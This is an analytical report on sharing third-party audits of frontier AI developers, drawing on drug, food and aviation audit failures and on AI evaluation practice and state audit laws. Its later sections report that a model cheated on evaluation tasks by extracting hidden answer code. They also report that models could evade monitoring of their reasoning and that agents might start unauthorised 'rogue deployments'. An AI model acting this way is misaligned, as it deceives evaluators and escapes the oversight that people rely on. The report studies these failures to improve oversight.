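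The FDA Group, a consultancy, cites the FDA commissioner's view that a routine inspection would probably not have revealed the problem. Standard laboratory tests do not easily detect NDMA, and inspectors mainly review the results of those tests. The European Medicines Agency likewise acknowledged in *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines* that nobody had previously recognised nitrosamines as a potential impurity in these drugs. This is the clearest example here of a common blind spot, the part of the missed-defect formula that adding auditors of the same kind cannot reduce.

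However, the impurity left traces in chromatograms, which are charts where each substance in a sample produces a peak. FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), a warning letter to the company, reports an unidentified peak in batches from 2012, in the region where NDMA would be expected. Huahai told inspectors that it had treated such a peak as noise. In June 2018, a customer testing for leftover solvents found an unknown peak and complained. Huahai then identified the substance as NDMA.

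The customer appears to have found the problem by questioning an unexplained result in a fairly ordinary test. A shared audit might therefore miss less if customers kept testing the product themselves and could compare odd results. For a frontier model, an auditor could ask the developer to list the results it had dismissed as errors or noise, then give the raw logs to someone who had not seen the developer's explanation.

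Huahai's investigation of the complaint was also too narrow. Huahai concluded that only one manufacturing process was affected, but the FDA found NDMA in valsartan made by another process that did not use the suspected solvent. The company had not properly considered whether shared equipment or recycled solvents might have spread the NDMA. When it argued that predicting NDMA would have gone beyond current industry practice, the FDA replied that industry practice does not always meet the legal requirements.

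Drug makers that bought the ingredient relied on Huahai's tests, their own audits, and, in Europe, often a certificate of suitability, which records a central assessment of how a supplier makes and tests an ingredient. Many drug makers can use the same certificate in their applications. After the discovery, the issuing body reassessed and suspended many of the certificates for valsartan and two related drugs. Because many customers rely on a central certificate, something missed in the assessment can affect them all, but the issuer can also warn them all at once.

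The European lessons-learnt group also concluded that drug makers had too little control over how their suppliers made ingredients, according to PharmTech. Citeline's *The EU's Top Valsartan Lesson* reports that the group recommended that suppliers collect information on how they developed a process and provide it during GMP inspections. An inspector who checks only whether a factory follows its approved process will not notice that the process itself creates a toxic impurity.

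Regulators also set limits meant to keep the added lifetime cancer risk from nitrosamines below 1 in 100,000. Spinei (2019), in *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*, puts the worst-case risk from Huahai's valsartan at 29.5 in 100,000, although the European Medicines Agency describes the risk at the levels found in medicines as very low. The agency eventually required manufacturers to review all human medicines for nitrosamines. It also suspended ranitidine, a heartburn drug that can form NDMA as it ages. The FDA blocked Huahai's imports in September 2018 and had closed its warning letter to the company by November 2021 (GaBI Online, *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter*, 2021).

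### Peanut Corporation of America

The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut butter and paste to food companies from a plant in Blakely, Georgia. In 2008 and 2009, its products caused a salmonella outbreak that made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. In March 2008, an auditor from AIB International, a large food-auditing organisation, had rated the plant "superior".

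Kellogg, which used Peanut Corporation's paste in its crackers, required suppliers to undergo an annual independent audit and relied on AIB's results. Peanut Corporation paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. The New York Times reported in March 2009 that the auditor had less than a day to check the plant, specialised in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts were readily susceptible to salmonella. He was not required to test for it. Congressional investigators later released an email in which an AIB auditor offered to help the plant's manager prepare for another audit.

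Federal inspectors found that the plant's own tests had detected salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008 and that it had shipped the products anyway. Prosecutors later showed that the company had also sent customers false laboratory certificates. A better auditor might have asked for the original laboratory records, but a company willing to forge certificates might have withheld them. Georgia's state inspectors, who visited on the FDA's behalf, had not seen the positive results either, because the company did not have to report them.

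Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the supplier's plants in Blakely in 2002 and Plainview, Texas, in 2006. It rejected the supplier both times, and its auditors found dead rodents at Plainview. This suggests that a customer with its own money and brand at risk may inspect more carefully than an auditor whom the supplier pays. The comparison is not direct, because Nestlé visited Blakely six years before AIB's "superior" rating and its later audit covered a different plant.

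Kellogg did not have Nestlé's findings. Nestlé had bought its peanuts elsewhere, as customers usually do, and Peanut Corporation had no reason to tell anyone why. If both companies had belonged to a scheme that circulated every report, Kellogg could have asked what had changed since 2002. Kellogg ended up recalling more than seven million cases of food, which cost it $65 million to $70 million.

After the outbreak, Kellogg said it would audit suppliers of high-risk ingredients itself. Georgia began requiring food companies to report positive tests for dangerous contaminants within 24 hours. A 2011 federal law created an accreditation scheme for auditors of foreign food plants. It required unannounced audits, set rules on conflicts of interest and made auditors tell the FDA immediately about serious risks to public health. The scheme did not cover American plants such as the one in Blakely.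 In 2015 a court sentenced Stewart Parnell, the former president of Peanut Corporation of America, to 28 years in prison.

### Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf, and they must apply its rules. Airlines and foreign regulators then rely on the FAA's certificate, so a manufacturer's mistake can pass through several organisations. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

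In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and allowed it to move the tail much further, but left it dependent on one sensor at a time.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing staff were at first responsible for 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, but for 79 of 91 by November 2016. FAA test pilots knew about the change to MCAS, but key FAA certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training airline pilots would need told the inspector general that they did not. The FAA had therefore received important information but did not pass it to everyone who needed it.

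Other information never reached the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. FAA guidance permitted this assumption, but US accident investigators criticised it because it did not account for the other alarms and warnings the pilots would face.

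In Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorised employees, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it, according to the House committee. Employees who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond. The survey also measures only perceptions and does not show that pressure caused any particular decision about MCAS. But if nearly three in ten employees worry about reporting pressure, a regulator cannot rely on employees to report it.

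A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and makes it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. It also requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews before letting the aircraft fly again, instead of relying on the FAA's decision.

Boeing's authorised employees worked for the company whose aircraft they assessed, so they were not third-party auditors. They resembled an AI developer's internal safety team when regulators and deployers reuse its results. An outside auditor could help by interviewing such a team in confidence and comparing its unpublished test results with what the developer told outsiders.

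Outside auditors can also depend on a client. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. However, a report for the German parliament criticised EY's weak checking of evidence more than its dependence on fees.

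### How sharing affects each cause

Each of the four main failures had several causes. Sharing the audit would make some of them more dangerous and others less so.

| Cause | Clearest example | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Common blind spot | Nobody expected nitrosamines in valsartan | Worse if it replaces different kinds of checks |
| Stale report | Baxter relied on Wyeth's 2002 audit | Worse unless reports expire |
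| Wrong scope | AIB's auditor did not have to test for salmonella | Better if users set the scope; worse if they license a finished report |
| Finding not passed on | Kellogg lacked Nestlé's findings | Better for auditors' findings; no help with what the auditee hides |
| Conflicted auditor | Boeing staff helped certify Boeing's aircraft | Unchanged unless sharing changes who hires and pays |

Sharing an audit is riskier when the separate checks it replaces would have differed from one another, because one of them might have caught what the shared audit misses. Years of separate audits did not reveal the NDMA in valsartan, so replacing them with one audit might have changed little. But replacing the laboratory test that prompted the June 2018 complaint could have delayed the discovery. Deployers who share an audit of an AI developer should therefore keep their own tests and incident logs,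 especially if they use the model in unusual ways.

An outdated report can mislead more people when it is easy to share. A report may also be accurate and recent but describe the wrong thing, as when the FDA used an inspection of the wrong factory. AI developers often give similar names to models that differ in important ways, and may update a model without changing its name. A shared report should therefore identify the exact model version and safeguards that the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they remain valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. This would work only if the developer reported changes promptly or let the auditor monitor them.

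Sharing can improve an audit's scope if customers join before the scope is set. Kellogg could have asked for salmonella tests if it had helped to commission AIB's audit, but not if it had licensed the finished report. Joint sponsors may still agree on a narrow scope to save money, and they can all overlook the same part of the supply chain. If the auditors did not examine an important risk, the report should give the reason, so that readers can tell a refusal from a decision to save time.

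Sharing audit reports most obviously helps when one customer has already found a problem. Nestlé could have given other buyers its findings and let each decide whether to drop the supplier, which would have reduced the antitrust risk. But sharing reports would not have revealed Peanut Corporation's positive tests or Boeing's simulator result, because the companies did not disclose them. To find those, auditors would have needed access to internal records or employees willing to talk to them.

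Sharing an audit report with more customers does not remove a conflict of interest, and one lenient auditor can mislead them all. A joint audit does at least let the customers hire and pay the auditor themselves. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Neither measure would protect a developer's own employees from pressure, so an outside auditor should check the employees' conclusions.

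The heparin case is also an argument for sharing audits. The inadequate audit in 2007 was Baxter's own rather than a shared one, although the subcommittee's staff cited the case as a reason to be wary of relying on industry's inspections. Baxter's audit took one person-day, and the FDA's inspection took ten. Ten customers that would each have sent one person for one day could together have paid for a single inspection of ten person-days.

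## The record of third-party AI evaluation

Outside evaluators of frontier AI have no equivalent of Rx-360's corrective action plans. They can usually only publish their findings and wait for the developer to act. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two co-authors searched the public record to see how often developers act on such findings.

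### How developers responded to findings

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and narrowed the set in steps.

| Step | Findings | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Any distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Empirical, about an identifiable model or developer, and possibly a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks |
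| Significant risks | 179 | Met further criteria that the researchers set in advance |
| No adequate public response | 154 | The company documented no specific and proportionate mitigation |

As far as the public can tell, developers responded adequately to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%. A response counted as adequate only if the company took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and then publicly documented the step and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A general promise to improve safety would not count, nor would a real fix that the company credited to its own staff.

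The researchers used the developers' frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard, so a developer cannot easily dismiss the findings as outside its responsibilities. This approach may also have excluded some real harms. Brundage and colleagues judge that company policies only partly cover problems such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

Governments did not make up for the developers' silence. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

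### Responses that outsiders cannot see

The Belfer Center researchers could observe only the findings that developers both acted on and publicly credited to the evaluator, which were about 14% of the significant findings. Developers may have acted on some of the other 86% without crediting the evaluator. The observed share would be 14% if developers acted on 28% of findings and credited the evaluator for half of those fixes, or if they acted on 70% and credited the evaluator for one fix in five.

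Some fixes have probably gone unseen, for several reasons. A company that describes a new safeguard in detail may help attackers get around it. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers sometimes use outside evaluators without naming them, which rules out explicit credit. An evaluator who finds a fault before release may report it privately, so the finding and the fix may both be missing from the public record. Developers had also had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 when the study came out.

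Other omissions could make the record look better than it is. A developer may announce a mitigation that doesn't work, and an evaluator may never publish its worst finding if its contract gives the developer a say over publication.

An unannounced fix also does little to help a deployer, which cannot tell whether the model it uses still has the fault. It has to test the model again or assume the fault remains. Evaluators could remove much of this uncertainty by numbering each serious finding and publishing the developer's reply beside it, even if the developer only says it disagrees. They could then retest whatever the developer reports as fixed.

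### What other oversight bodies can require

The Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that developers could respond more consistently if AI evaluation had formal mechanisms, modelled on those sectors, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

Such mechanisms include the FDA's warning letter on valsartan, Georgia's reporting rule for food companies and the PCAOB's reviews of audit files. Charnock and colleagues add that US law provides for on-site inspection of nuclear plants and banks.

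The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI evaluators, because most are private groups with no legal standard to enforce. Rx-360's auditors are a closer match, since they also cannot force a supplier to do anything. But they report to customers who can buy elsewhere, which is largely why suppliers correct their faults. Few AI evaluators report to a developer's customers. If deployers commissioned an audit together, they could put this commercial pressure on developers even without a new law.

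### Time, access and staff

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the state of third-party AI assessment at the end of 2025. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model and often had only days, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear power takes months. Most had the same access as ordinary users. The few who could test a model before release seldom received it more than a few weeks before launch.

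Practical problems used up some of that time. Developers set low limits on how many requests an evaluator could send. Some bugs appeared only after a test had been running for hours. Developers sometimes updated a model during the evaluation, which invalidated earlier results, or substituted a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. They often declined to rule out training on the evaluator's questions, which could raise a model's score on the next test without making it any safer.

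Third-party AI evaluation probably employed a few hundred people full time. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had annual funding of £66 million. Evaluators typically had a fraction of the computing power, staff and specialised tools available to developers' own safety teams.

API testing remains the norm, but METR has since obtained deeper access in a few cases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models for a one-month assessment. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The companies also shared confidential information about how their staff used and monitored AI agents.

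METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

This pilot is the closest the AI industry has come to a shared audit, because METR examined four developers in the same period and anyone can read the result. However, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the developers. A bank choosing between two of them would learn about risks across the industry but little about which developer manages those risks better.

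### Contracts and goodwill

In early 2026, evaluators almost always worked under confidential contracts that they negotiated separately with each developer. Outsiders seldom saw the terms on scope, access or publication. METR has since disclosed enough to show that these terms can vary a good deal, even between two projects with the same developer.

Under the pilot agreements, companies had no right to approve the public report, though they could withhold their own confidential information. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without the public being told. Four companies stayed, and readers can't tell whether another left because it disliked what METR was finding.

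OpenAI had more control over a later report. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the text. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could still have legally blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

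Evaluators may soften their work even when nobody asks them to. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot's design, including the option to leave silently, and made METR slower to object to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. According to METR's website, developers have also given it free access and tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model. An evaluator can therefore depend on developers for what it needs to do its work, even if it takes no fee.

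Government evaluators don't need a developer's fees, but they can come under political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at a Commerce Department AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, were asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Measurements that need the developer's help

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that testing can be difficult even with fairly good access. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, all through an API. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human takes) that it completes in 50% of attempts.

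The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
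| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly because of other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. It warned that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. In September, OpenAI published a system card describing its tests of GPT-6 Astra. The card reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitoring of their reasoning when testers told them to. Astra may simply be better behaved,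 but a deployer could not safely assume that METR's reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol also applies to Astra.

### One review in detail

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on whether its models could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe in this way was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and published its conclusions on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 was already on the market.

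Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material, and METR also drew on confidential information from an earlier review. METR's main task was to decide whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and it decided that the evidence did not.

Much of the evidence came from an internal survey about the use of the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse, and that its framing could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

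METR objected to the argument as well as the data. Anthropic had focused on full automation, but AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced the researchers, which could contribute to the same danger. METR recommended a larger, more detailed survey and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated research in any of them. A pass-or-fail certificate would have recorded only that METR and the developer agreed, omitting METR's criticism of the evidence.

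Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one that anticipated the changes, and advised readers to use the first. METR had done the same in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted copy (METR, 2026). Publishing both reviews lets readers see what a developer corrected. Rx-360's sponsors could not see this when a supplier edited the audit report before they saw it.

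Anthropic's revision would probably not qualify as a response under the Belfer Center's rules, because correcting an argument does not mitigate a risk. A scheme that tracks developers' replies should therefore record corrections to evidence separately from changes to models and safeguards.

### What developers' frameworks promise

Developers describe some of their plans for outside review in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Several companies scored higher on external audit than they did overall.

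| Company | Score for external audit | What the framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual outside audits of compliance with the framework |
| Anthropic | 75% | Roughly annual outside reviews of procedural compliance |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems and provoke bad behaviour |
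| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% each | Possible outside input, with no commitment to an audit |

Anthropic limited its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company had run the required tests and sent the results to the right people, but would not judge whether the tests were any good. Such a review would leave out criticisms like METR's objections to the survey. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, also promised compliance audits, which can reveal only as much as the framework's rules allow.

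All 12 companies scored zero on whether their frameworks commit them to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. METR's pilot agreements gave it more editorial freedom than any of the companies had promised in those frameworks, but a developer can offer worse terms next time.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Several developers have since revised their frameworks. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes the newer versions as fuller but finds that some still lack genuinely independent audits. Even when a company gives a body the power to order outside review, that body may not use it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have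 requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

### Whether evaluators duplicate one another's work

Shared audits spare drug suppliers repeated visits. They would do the same for AI developers only if several outsiders were repeating the same assessment, and there is little sign of this.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) provides the largest relevant count, covering 101,955 published results from 30 organisations. Of 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark (a standard test), 98.2% had results from only one party. About 900 had results from two or more, and only 180 had results from both the developer and an outsider. These are test scores rather than audits, and the count misses cases where two groups study the same risk with different benchmarks. Even so, it would have to be very wrong to be consistent with the dozens of similar inspections that Rx-360 describes.

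No public register lists who tested which model for which risk, and system cards often omit names, so an exact count of outside testers is impossible. The documented cases suggest there are few. Anthropic's June 2026 summary of its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 names one outside tester, METR, for automated AI research. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version to test for some risks but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks.

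Two groups measured how long a task GPT-6 Astra can complete in half its attempts without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute, using only mathematics tasks, estimated 30 minutes. Because the groups used different tasks, their agreement is better evidence than a second run of one test would have been.

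Evaluators also repeat some of the developer's work, often on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says the reasons for outside assessment include confirming a developer's claims, applying independent methods and adding expertise. A shared audit should keep this repetition, because an outside check that relied on the developer's result would not be independent.

Specialisation further reduces overlap. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, while Transluce, another evaluator, emphasises access to models' inner workings. A developer that hires all three gets different assessments, and dropping two to save money would leave risks unexamined.

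Drug companies hoped to save by replacing separate audits with a shared one. In frontier AI, this would currently save close to nothing, because there are few separate audits to replace. This could change if insurers, regulators and large customers each began to demand a separate audit.

Developers can already reuse some of their preparation for outside assessments. OpenAI gave METR a general set-up guide for outside assessors, and updated its questionnaire answers from the earlier pilot instead of starting again. Standard contracts could save more work, because each evaluator now negotiates its own.

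### Whether access or staff is scarcer

The break-in at Hugging Face let evaluators investigate a serious incident from inside a developer, but they had too little access and too few people. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. That is at most 18 person-days, while the FDA spent ten on a single heparin plant. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and twice invited the investigators back to look at more data.

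According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A larger team could have read more of the records itself, but it still could not have queried the model, because OpenAI did not allow access to it.

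Most evaluators are probably limited more by access than by staff, since they see only what ordinary users see and hiring more people would not change that. Staff are the tighter limit for the few organisations that developers give more access. Brundage and colleagues report that these organisations already have to choose which assessments to take on, and think that evaluators could soon cover the whole industry at the lower assurance levels but could not meet demand for the highest. Demand is also growing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators.

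The shortage of auditors is a better argument for sharing audits than any current duplication. As a hypothetical example, suppose a moderately deep audit takes five people six months, or 2.5 person-years. Auditing ten developers once would take 25 person-years, a tenth of what a workforce of 250 can do in a year. If ten deployers each commissioned a separate audit of every developer, the audits would take 250 person-years, or the whole workforce for a year. If two independent teams audited each developer and reported to all ten deployers, the audits would take 50 person-years.

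## Laws and commitments on access and reuse

Developers have mostly decided for themselves which outsiders to admit, what to show them and who may read the results. A new Illinois law will take part of that control away from the largest developers in 2028. Until then, evaluators depend on contracts, a voluntary European code and promises that several chief executives made in September 2026.

| Law or code | Status | What developers must do | Who gets the results |
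|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits start in January 2028 | Hire an independent auditor every year | The state and the public, after redaction |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Nothing | Not specified |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; register due by January 2029 | Nothing, but auditors must register | The audited company |
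| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026 | Nothing; a state commission studies licensing | Not applicable |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | Arrange outside model evaluations, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office |

None of these gives a deployer the right to commission its own audit.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 according to that article, or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

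The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to hire an auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. Under those rules, the developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The audit should catch a developer that skips tests it promised to run, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the tests are adequate or whether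 the model is safe.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A hospital will therefore learn little from the report about whether a model gives wrong doses or leaks patient records. Bystanders may benefit more than customers do, whereas customers benefit more when they set an audit's scope.

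Auditors will have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes and copying. The Act does not mention staff interviews or queries to the model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but should settle the point in the contract.

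The Illinois Act's rules on auditor independence are fairly limited. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the results. But the developer still chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire someone else the next year. Plants in Gujarat had the same powers over their auditors under the ordinary system that produced so many false reports. The Act also doesn't require developers to rotate auditors or anyone to repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

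The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials can request the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. It also exempts any unredacted copies that officials hold from public records requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to see some.

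Anyone will be able to read the published report, so it will be shared with readers the developer cannot choose. Rx-360's suppliers, by contrast, can refuse a licence to any customer. However, a deployer that relies on a misleading report cannot sue under the Act, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

The penalty for failing to have an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit giving moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so the first penalty would cost a developer no more than the audit. Every covered company has annual revenue above $500 million, so that penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity would probably deter developers more than the penalty would.

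A developer may also comply by meeting an equivalent federal requirement, if the federal rules include independent audits at least as strict as those in the Illinois Act. The Act has no similar provision for accepting audits carried out for another state or for the European Union, though a developer can still hire one auditor to write several reports from the same evidence.

There is not yet a federal audit requirement that could substitute for the state ones. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models (Latham & Watkins). Congress could override the state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced much state law. If Congress passed something similar before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

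### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. These are auditors that the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

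SB 813 comes closer than the other state laws to encouraging reuse. The agency must, as far as practicable, avoid duplicate obligations by accepting audits and assessments that a company prepared to meet substantially similar requirements elsewhere. But this provision applies only to its own section, which mainly sets requirements for verification organisations rather than developers, so it is unclear how much duplicate work it would prevent.

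Legislators removed the strongest incentive for developers to volunteer for audits. In an early draft, certification was a defence against claims for injury or damage that the certified model caused. A later draft presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless a claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. The drafts would have given developers a good reason to pay for an audit, but also to look for a lenient auditor.

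The second law creates a public register of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer follows its published framework would probably qualify, but a test of whether a model can write attack code might not.

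The auditor's report must describe anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. The FDA's classifications of its heparin inspections left out such gaps. But the auditor does not have to give the report to anyone except the audited company. A deployer would have to ask the developer for a copy, and could require one in its contract.

AB 1405 also bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from assigning anyone who had a material role in the matter under audit during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

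Virginia has gone less far. Steptoe (2026) lists HB 797 among the state laws enacted by early August. The law directs the legislature's technology commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. It advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures and supports this kind of legislation.

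### The European code and "similarly safe" models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as those to public health and safety. Companies can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The code's signatories promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. Developers send the results to the EU's AI Office as part of a longer report on the model. They must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a deployer may never see what the evaluators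 found.

The code has two exceptions to the promise of outside evaluation. One applies when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through an open call lasting 20 working days, and cannot find any. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. Because so few evaluators are available, developers may be able to use this exception quite often.

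The other exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison applies to one risk at a time and works roughly as follows:

1. The reference model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment, or have been on sale before the code appeared. The developer must know enough about how it works and have no good reason to think its risk unacceptable.
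2. The developer must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
3. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
4. There must be no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

A developer can therefore reuse an old assessment for a new model, whereas Rx-360's customers share one audit of a supplier. The third condition normally rules out a new flagship model, because such a model will score higher than its predecessor. The exception is more useful for small updates, cheaper versions and models some way behind the frontier.

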